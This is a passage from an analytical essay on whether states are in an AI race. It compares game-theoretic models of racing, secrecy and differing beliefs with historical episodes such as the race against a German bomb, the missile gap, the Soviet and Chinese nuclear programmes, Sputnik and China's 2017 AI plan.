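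Their analysis of secrecy is relevant to any pair of rivals. If a firm's internal models become visible only after a delay L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. With a delay of a year and safety research moving at half speed (g = 0.5), the cheating firm gains the equivalent of six months at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is great enough, pacing is possible at any delay, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the risk.

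*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats another kind of uncertainty, about whether superintelligence is possible at all. It rates the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty, its formulas imply that a state that rates the harm above about 1.6 should pause if its rival does. A state that rates it above about 8.9 should pause even if its rival races. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They fall so far partly because, in these formulas, cutting corners also has less effect on who wins when uncertainty is greater.

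A doubter is by definition less certain, so it has more reason to stay out in this model than in the RAND model. Following a racer is also dangerous in itself here, because the risk depends on how the winner behaved, and a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A sufficiently frightened state therefore refuses to follow, whereas every state follows in the RAND model. The model still assumes that both states make the same estimate of how bad losing control would be, and it leaves differing beliefs for later work.

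*Racing to Ruin* comes closer to modeling a disagreement, though its players are unsure about each other. Two firms advance until they stop, and neither can restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger of advancing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a stopped rival. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

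A state that expects a fast takeoff and races regardless would look, to a worried rival that doubts one, exactly like a state that would never stop. The racing state may be reasoning carefully from a high probability of fast takeoff, and it might stop if that probability fell. But a rival that attributes the racing to recklessness would never wait to find out. Better monitoring is only a partial remedy. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to see the other stop before stopping itself.

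### A race between two states that each trust only themselves

The newest model with an explicit difference in beliefs, Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), concerns safety. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. A deployment succeeds with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster of size D for everyone. The leader pays I to deploy and takes most of the prize V, and the follower gets a share S. Because the follower suffers the disaster too, D cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

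If I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is zero, a state deploys first once the prize passes 12.5. If D is 30, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when the prize passes 20. Between 12.5 and 20, each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, which Tan calls the suicide region. D drops out of the decision, as c does in the RAND model, but Tan's result rests on a stronger assumption because it compares only leading and following. If each state could hold back and expect the other to do the same, D would matter again. Tan replies that the race has already started, so it is too late to deter the rival from accelerating.

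Tan then assumes that each state believes its own safety work is better. If a state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, deploying first seems to lower everyone's risk of disaster by 20 percentage points. With D at 30, this adds 6 to the value of going first, and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 5. With D at 60, the threshold falls below zero, so the state deploys however small the prize. Tan calls this effect, in which a greater fear of disaster makes the state hurry, the saviour's trap, and says leaders of American AI companies have justified their own racing in this way.

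If both states reason like this, at least one must be wrong about whose AI is safer, and neither can use the model to find out which. A state that doubts a fast takeoff could fall into the same trap if it distrusts the believer's engineers and races to keep a dangerous technology out of their hands. None of these models gives two states different probabilities of a fast takeoff, so the thresholds in the extended RAND model remain illustrative, and nobody has tested them against a fuller model.

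### If the loser can catch up or steal the prize

All these calculations assume that coming first is worth more than coming second. Abraham and colleagues call a second-mover advantage plausible and significant. If B exceeds A, then (0.5 − x)(A − B) is negative, and neither starting a race nor joining one is worthwhile, even with no danger and no private cost. Tan's formula gives a similar result even while second place is worth less than first. Raising the follower's share from nothing to 40 per cent raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. The threshold grows without limit as the share approaches half, so a state that expects to copy the leader cheaply would wait.

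*Against racing to AGI* challenges the standard argument for racing by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Initially, two states that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a lone racer gets 4 while its rival gets nothing. The paper lowers the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. It then lowers the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

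That conclusion is only narrowly right. With the new payoffs, a state facing a rival that holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a state facing a racer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, so a state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The paper's stronger argument is that racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. This applies only to a rival that responds, such as a doubter at 13.5 per cent, and not to one that would stay out anyway.

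One argument that the winner's advantage wouldn't last is that rivals could steal the winning model. The paper cites a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take more than a few months. A rival that can steal a finished model, and has the skill to run and improve it, doesn't need to win the race. It may also be able to train its own system on the outputs of the leader's public model, a technique called distillation.

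Theft can enter the RAND model in two ways. Stealing a finished model raises the value of second place, which narrows the gap between first and second. Stealing research along the way brings the slower state closer to an even chance of coming first. In both cases, shown in the last two rows of the table, even a state certain of a fast takeoff no longer races regardless. A believer that expects to lose its secrets should therefore be less keen to race alone. Instead of slowing down, it could spend on secrecy, which would protect the prize but raise the cost of racing.

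Believers have a good answer to the argument from theft, which is that in a fast takeoff even a model stolen three months ago would be far out of date, so the thief would have to steal again or keep up with its own chips. Copying closes gaps best when progress is slow. So far, distillation hasn't fully closed the gap between Chinese and American models in evaluations. The doubter's confidence that followers always catch up therefore rests partly on its belief that there will be no fast takeoff, and can't serve as independent evidence for that belief.

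The size of the lead also depends on what the doubter does. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that no single step in capability may be decisive, and that a decisive advantage might require being perhaps fifteen steps ahead. If so, a believer would probably never get far enough ahead of a state that keeps pace, though it might if the other state stays out. The RAND model uses the same A and B in both cases, but in practice the prize would probably be larger when only one side races. The follower's record of catching up comes from a period when it was trying to, so a doubter that relies on this record to justify ignoring a racer would be changing the conditions that produced it.

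## The race against a German bomb and the missile gap

A frightened believer would rather nobody raced, but it will start racing once it thinks its rival is likely enough to be racing already. Americans guessed that Germany was racing in the early 1940s and that the Soviet Union was in the late 1950s. Both times they had very little information, and the rival was doing much less than they feared.

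### Why the Allies expected a German bomb

Scientists in Germany split uranium in 1938, and the country still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead in developing a nuclear weapon. Physicists who had fled Europe worried most. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. Szilard was a conditional racer, who would have preferred that nobody have the bomb but thought it would be worse if only Hitler had it.

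Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and fear of a German bomb peaked the following summer. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had reached the same conclusions, which also suited him because he wanted his own project to move faster. That summer the Americans moved from research to production, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a year.

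### What Germany decided in 1942

Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), which gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research on reactors continued.

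The Germans were roughly right about how long a bomb would take. The Americans, with far greater resources, took three years from the summer of 1942 to their first test in July 1945, by which time Germany had surrendered. But the Germans were wrong to think that the Americans were also extremely unlikely to succeed. In August 1945 the Allies were holding Heisenberg and other German physicists at Farm Hall, a house in England, and secretly recording their conversations. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) recounts that the physicists did not believe the first news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some amateur in America had fooled the authorities.

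Compton and Heisenberg each mistakenly assumed that the other side had weighed the evidence as he had. Compton, who believed a bomb could be built during the war, therefore thought he was in a race with Germany when he was not. Heisenberg, who doubted it, did not realize that the Americans were racing to build one.

### Why the project continued without a rival

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. Its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for a serious bomb project, and they saw none of the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this. In January 1944 he agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he insisted on proof that there was no bomb project, which spies could not supply. He wanted the Allies first to explain away reports that Germany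 had enough raw material and that its scientists had taken an early interest.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies, found Heisenberg's correspondence at the university in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, by which time the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists.

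By then the project had another purpose. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, had told the president in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because he thought his reason for being there had gone, and he was the only scientist to do so. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 others petitioned the government to use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

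Belfield argues that the believers' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world perhaps a decade early. That figure is speculative, and readers of his essay objected that hindsight makes the scientists look more foolish than they were. He accepts that they were arguably right to begin. In 1942 even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only one with the bomb was a good reason to build one. Carrying on in 1944 is much harder to justify as a response to Germany, because the British had by then looked for a German programme and found almost nothing.

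The winner's monopoly did not last either. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in August 1949.

### How analysts imagined a missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground and then dictate terms. In *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA concedes that its estimates contributed to the scare, but says the surge in Soviet missile and space flights caused it.

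The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he declared that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. A panel of American experts then found that the Soviets had carried out only 25 ICBM tests, not the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. Figures in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), show that later forecasts were still far too high.

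| Middle of | Agreed American forecast of launchers | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Part of the dispute was about what to forecast. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the gap had disappeared because analysts were now estimating how many missiles the Soviets intended to build, rather than how many they could build. Senators were suspicious of the change. But estimates of what the Soviets could build could only give a worst case, because a large industrial country can build a great many missiles if it gives up enough of everything else.

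The agencies also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence for Soviet missile sites. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a large missile force would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence, and U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

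Both arguments depend on how likely the searchers were to miss a large programme. Suppose an analyst is 70 per cent sure that one exists, and then a search finds nothing. If the searchers would miss it half the time, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 54 per cent. If they would miss it one time in ten, it should fall to 19 per cent. Inlow's arithmetic supports the second assumption. The Air Force instead raised its forecast for 1963 to 700 missiles, while the Army and Navy expected 200.

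Parkinson and Potter observe that the many dissents in that forecast served each service's short-term interests. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith. He could be right, because people with a budget at stake can misread ambiguous evidence without lying.

### What the satellites found

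On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped. The first usable satellite photographs arrived that August. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. According to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence agencies estimated in September that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States, though the Air Force still dissented.

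According to the same estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably chose to build only a handful and wait for a better missile. They did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. American analysts had assumed that Moscow would rush to build the weapon that most threatened the United States, but it had given priority to the shorter-range missiles.

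The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961. By September 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 on submarines, according to McNamara (1967) in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that security meant planning for a "worst plausible case". He doubted that the Soviets were seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but called the question in a sense irrelevant, since America would keep its own forces strong enough whatever they intended. Planners who follow this rule have little reason to change their plans when they learn that a rival isn't racing.

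The build-up had reasons other than the imaginary gap. The agencies expected the Soviet force to grow quickly once the new missile was ready, and submarine missiles are hard to destroy in a surprise attack. The Pentagon also cut the Minuteman programme to half its planned size, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*.

### Whether the Americans provoked the Soviet build-up

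The Soviet Union built large numbers of ICBMs later in the 1960s, and historians still disagree about how much the American build-up caused this. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* supports the view that it mattered, since it faults American forecasts in that decade for failing to foresee the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. Khrushchev had kept defence spending fairly stable, but the leaders who overthrew him in 1964 abandoned his restraint. TIME's *The Soviets* puts the American advantage in nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at roughly ten to one, and lists the humiliation of backing down as one cause of his fall.

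The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours strong American nuclear forces, describes American programmes since the 1960s as reactions to opponents' programmes and rejects the idea that the United States drove the race. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared American forecasts with what the Soviets later built and found that Soviet deployment exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases and the top in 42.

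Wohlstetter's count shows that Americans did not always exaggerate the Soviet threat. It is much weaker evidence about what drove the Soviets, because forecasters who failed to anticipate a reaction to American missiles would have made the same underestimates. The dates are better evidence, and they indicate that the Soviet Union would probably have built a large force even without the American lead. Work on the second Soviet ICBM probably began in about 1958, before the United States had deployed many missiles, and American analysts believed in 1961 that Moscow already wanted several hundred launchers. The American lead more likely affected the final size of the Soviet force and how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to pay for it.

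### Where AI differs

These two cases are not a fair sample, because Belfield chose them as cautionary tales. He acknowledges that states also underestimate their rivals, as when Americans believed the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. He also describes a race the Soviets ran by mistake. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, but the Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them. Partly for that reason, they built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rivals may therefore not believe a state that honestly gives up a race.

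A rival's progress should be easier to judge in AI than it was in these earlier races. Compton had to guess what German physicists could do, whereas American and Chinese companies sell their models to the public, researchers on each side read the other's papers, and anyone can download many of the Chinese models. An American official can therefore get a fair idea of how far behind Chinese laboratories are, except for models the laboratories have not released. Belfield suggests also watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending.

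The other government's intentions are much harder to work out. Satellite photographs could settle the argument over the missile gap in 1961 because an ICBM launch site had only one use. Data centres have many uses, so satellites would not settle an argument over an "AGI gap" in the same way.

Private money also makes an AI race harder to stop. Belfield calculated in 2022 that a rapid American push to AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. Graylin estimates that the United States already spends more than ten times that on AI, much of it from companies that expect to profit whatever China does. The war with Japan kept the atomic project going after the German threat had faded. Similarly, AI companies already have customers, so proof that Beijing was not racing would remove only one of their reasons to continue.

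The comparison also breaks down over who is in danger. Scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, but the finished bomb mainly threatened the people it was aimed at, while advanced AI might escape its builders' control. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet compares the competitors to cities that each hurry to bring a wooden horse inside their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

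Germany's 1942 decision also held for the rest of the war, because reversing it would have required years of construction that Germany could not undertake. China could reverse course much faster by taking over its companies' laboratories. Groves was wrong to keep doubting the British report in 1944, but an American official relying on a similar report about China today would need a new one every few months.

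## States that dismissed a weapon and then mobilised to build it

Germany never reversed its June 1942 decision against a full bomb programme, but other states that at first paid little attention to a new technology later rushed to build it. A state that believes in a technology and is racing an indifferent rival needs to know how such reversals happen, because the rival may change its mind.

The usual account has four steps. Scientists or spies warn a government that a technology is possible and that a rival may be working on it. The government dismisses the warning, or accepts it but puts other things first. A shock, such as an explosion or a rocket launch, then makes the technology impossible to ignore. Finally, the government begins a crash mobilisation. Writers have applied this account to the Soviet atomic bomb, the Chinese bomb, the American response to Sputnik and China's AI plan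 of 2017. Only the Soviet case fits it closely, and even there the account describes the dismissal somewhat inaccurately.

### The Soviet bomb

By 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The German invasion that June stopped most of their work. In October a spy in London gave Moscow the secret report that had led Churchill to decide to build a bomb. In it, British physicists concluded that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough and that the work would take two or three years. Moscow did nothing, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected a trap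 because the material from his British spies seemed too good.

Another warning came from Georgy Flerov, a physicist without access to secret intelligence. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and concluded, rightly, that the Americans had a secret project. He sent Igor Kurchatov, a senior colleague, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, according to the New York Review of Books.

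On 28 September, Stalin signed a decree restarting the research. The decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive), gave the Academy of Sciences until the following April to report whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kurchatov, who took charge, wondered whether he should be doing something more useful for the war. When he read the British report that autumn, he told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

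The intelligence kept improving, but the project stayed small. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed on the implosion method, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Yet a letter in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support in September 1944. Holloway estimates that the project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. In May its leaders asked for another 400 for Kurchatov's laboratory.

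Three months later the United States destroyed Hiroshima. On 20 August, two weeks after the attack, Stalin created a special committee under Beria to run a crash programme. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

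The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the decree. The test alarmed the Americans, who had expected the Soviets to take longer, but it came two years later than Kurchatov had promised. Problems had forced his engineers to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year.

Stalin's neglect of the bomb was more reasonable than it looks, because he was fighting for survival and a weapon at least three years away could not help him. His spies had argued that a bomb was possible, but he did not understand how much it would matter after the war until Hiroshima. An intelligence service could likewise convince its government that a rival's AI was improving itself without persuading it to change its budget.

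The Soviet Union then did the same with the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 its physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria, preoccupied with the atomic test, did nothing. President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme at the end of January 1950. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within four weeks. This time the Soviet Union mobilised in response to an announcement, before its rival had built the weapon.

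### The paper tiger

In August 1946 Mao Zedong, then fighting a civil war, told an American journalist that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger". China tested one 18 years later. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) shows that Mao had been interested in the bomb all along, though his remark is often cited as a dismissal he came to regret. He did believe that people, not weapons, decided wars, but he also wanted to keep his followers from being intimidated. Afterwards, the head of his secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy.

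In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the Soviet atomic test to reassure him that the Soviet Union could protect China, but Mao became more determined to have his own bomb. When Mao raised the subject with Nikita Khrushchev in October 1954, Khrushchev advised him to concentrate on the economy and offered only a small research reactor. The Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme at a meeting on 15 January 1955, where Mao said that China had been too busy with other things to attend to the matter.

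The shock in this case is harder to identify. The Atomic Heritage Foundation attributes the decision largely to American nuclear threats, and quotes Mao as saying that a nation that did not want to be intimidated had to have "this thing". Shen and Xia put more weight on opportunity, since prospectors had just found uranium and the Soviet Union was offering help. The two explanations are compatible, since the threats gave Mao a reason to build a bomb and Soviet help made 1955 a good time to start.

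The Chinese programme also took longer to become a crash effort. Guidelines of July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, gave it priority over all other reconstruction projects. The Soviet Union had begun helping with uranium enrichment and warhead design in 1957, but it withdrew its promise of a model bomb in June 1959 and recalled its last nuclear advisers in 1960. According to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*, the Chinese renamed the project 596 after the year and month of the broken promise. They tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, nearly ten years after deciding to build one.

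Mao never changed his public line. Thirteen days after approving the programme, he told Finland's first envoy that China had nothing to fear, in a conversation published as *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955). UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported that the Chinese government again called the bomb a paper tiger in its statement on its own test. Stalin had likewise told a British newspaper's correspondent in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, while his officials' internal documents called the Soviet bomb "Problem Number One". Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from their monopoly.

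A state that is behind in a technology has a motive to belittle it, whatever the state believes. An outsider who took Mao at his word in 1955 would have concluded that China doubted the value of nuclear weapons just as it started to build them. When a Chinese official plays down superintelligence today, while American laboratories lead, outsiders learn equally little about what China believes.

### Sputnik and the calm president

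President Dwight Eisenhower knew before October 1957 that Soviet scientists were working on a satellite, and his advisers had told him that launching one would bring a great psychological advantage. He did not think this was worth a race. The American satellite was a scientific project whose budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million, and his government gave top priority to long-range missiles.

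The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Five days later, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", although it proved that Soviet rockets were powerful (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). The public was much more worried, and the strength of its reaction surprised the administration, according to NASA.

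Eisenhower also had a reason for calm that he did not give the reporters. According to a NASA history, his officials were trying to establish that satellites may fly over other countries, because American spy satellites would need to do so. Sputnik helped their case by setting a precedent. Eisenhower said at the news conference that useful surveillance from space was a long way off, but the first usable American satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived less than three years later.

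In November 1957 the Soviet Union launched a half-ton satellite carrying a dog. The United States put its own first satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik 1. That year the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund ambitious military research. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science and language teaching. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) traces both laws to concern about growing technological competition with the Soviet Union.

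Eisenhower never concluded that he had misjudged Sputnik, and he was right that it had little immediate military importance. The pressure to mobilise came from voters, newspapers and Congress. In a democracy, an achievement by a rival that believes in the technology can therefore set off a large state programme, even if the officials who assess the achievement think it unimportant.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

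In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the Chinese game of Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. Two months later the State Council published a plan to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls Ke's defeat China's "Sputnik moment". CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cites two professors who advise Beijing and told the *New York Times* that the matches had galvanised the country's politicians.

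Scholars who translated the plan explained it without mentioning AlphaGo. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Rogier Creemers attributes it to the habits of central planning. Officials identify the country's main problem, which they then took to be low productivity, and draw up plans for every smaller problem that follows from it. He argues that the plan was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims, from cheaper health care to better traffic, and little detail on how to reach them. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster point to the role of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly all its existing programmes.

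The dates support those who doubt that the Go matches prompted China's AI plan. A Chinese ministry had mentioned AI in an official notice by July 2015, eight months before Lee Se-dol lost, and the State Council is unlikely to have drafted a plan involving so many ministries in the two months after Ke Jie's defeat. The 2016 match could have influenced the plan. Chinese officials took the later match seriously enough to ban local websites from covering it, and the researcher Gabriele de Seta thinks they feared the damage to national pride. The matches probably helped the planners get attention and money for something they already wanted.

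China's mobilisation also fell short of a crash effort. The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025, up from about 10 billion at the time, but the Council on Foreign Relations found few concrete steps for getting there. The megaproject that followed was small and scattered. If this was a Sputnik moment, it led to a wide programme of applications, much like what a government with the diffusion view would have wanted anyway.

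### When dismissal was right

These cases make dismissal look like a mistake more often than it is, because historians write more about dismissed weapons that turned out to work than about those that governments were right not to build.

When Khrushchev was claiming that missiles would soon confine bombers and fighters to museums, a reporter asked Eisenhower at his news conference whether the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, was out of date. Eisenhower said it was not. Replacing the old weapons would take a long time and depend on cost and accuracy, he said, and the change would be evolutionary, not revolutionary. That prediction held up well. The B-52 bomber, which had entered service two years earlier, is still flying in 2026.

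Eisenhower's answer was close to the diffusion view of AI, and it was correct about how fast missiles would displace aircraft. But his government had also given missiles top priority, so he would have lost little if Khrushchev had been right. A government that doubts a fast takeoff could copy him by funding frontier research as insurance while telling its public that AI will spread slowly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that government from a cautious believer in a fast takeoff.

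### What made late mobilisation work

The Soviet Union could start late partly because its spies had saved its physicists some of the work. Fuchs's information was new to these physicists, who had no plutonium to study, and Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American design to save time. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. By 1945 the physicists had a detailed description of the weapon, so for much of the next four years their main task was producing plutonium.

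The Soviet Union also benefited from knowing that a bomb would work, and the hydrogen bomb helps to separate this advantage from theft. In 1948 Fuchs supplied an early American concept for such a bomb, which Soviet officials gave to one of two research groups. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group and did not see it, devised the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953. For the far more powerful two-stage bomb, Holloway finds that Soviet physicists worked out the American principle themselves. Shortly before their test in November 1955, they told the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought so because of the size of the American explosions. The first American test of that kind had taken place in November 1952, so the Soviets, knowing that somebody had succeeded, caught up in three years without a stolen design.

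Materials turned out to be less of a barrier than the Americans had hoped. General Groves of the Manhattan Project claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. Soviet officials did not know where they would get uranium for their bomb, but within a year their prospectors had found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a country cannot mine them and has to buy them, smuggle them or build factories that take years to perfect.

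Above all, the American lead was slow to become decisive. Holloway describes a study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, based on official American figures, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union in 1953, when it had about 1,000 atomic bombs. By 1957, with hydrogen bombs and perhaps 5,000 weapons in all, it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for eight years. Stalin had also judged, correctly, that the Americans were demobilising and would not attack in the late 1940s.

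The Soviet Union could be safe from American demands without matching the American arsenal. In the mid-1950s it had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States, whose stockpile had passed 20,000 by 1960. The first Soviet bomb gave the Americans something to fear, and each later one added to that. Catching up meant reaching the fixed standard the Americans had set in 1945, even as their lead in numbers kept growing.

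### The arithmetic of delay

A fast takeoff would change this because the standard the rival had to match would keep rising. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, and AI then triples the speed of its research. Its rival doubts that anything unusual is happening and continues at the old pace. Over the next year the leader makes 36 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from 6 months to 30.

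In general, the gap after a delay is the initial lead plus the delay times (speed-up − 1). The table applies this rule to the same six-month lead, with each gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Leader's speed-up | Gap after a 6-month delay | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twofold | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Threefold | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| Fivefold | 30 | 54 | 102 |

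If the doubter then mobilises and reaches the leader's threefold pace, the gap stays at 30 months of ordinary progress, or ten months at the new pace. To close it within two years, the doubter would have to progress at more than four times the ordinary pace while the leader stayed at three. If the leader's speed-up had grown from threefold to sixfold halfway through the year of delay, the gap would be 48 months instead of 30.

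These figures assume that none of the leader's progress reaches the doubter. In practice, researchers publish, staff change jobs and companies sell their models. If learning from the leader let the doubter work at twice the old pace during the year, the gap would grow only to 18 months. The arithmetic also doesn't show how much a gap would matter against a rival with nuclear weapons.

The conditions that let the Soviet Union catch up would only partly hold for AI. Soviet engineers could still use a 1945 bomb design in 1949, but if AI progressed at three times its normal pace, a stolen model would be a year of normal progress out of date in four months.

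There may never be a proof of AI's power as public as Hiroshima. A leading laboratory can keep its best model inside the company, so outsiders see only indirect signs of it. Public models are partial proof, but officials can dismiss them more easily than a destroyed city. A lesser shock may still be enough to make a state mobilise, since Chinese officials pressed their companies to match Anthropic's Mythos. But a doubting state that hears of an astonishing model only from its spies may suspect disinformation, as Beria did when he received reports on the atomic bomb in 1941.

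The believer and the doubter disagree about whether the lead would again be slow to become decisive. The doubter thinks it can wait and mobilise later if it has to. Waiting does it little harm if it is right about how slowly a lead turns into power, but otherwise the plan fails in the situation it was meant for.

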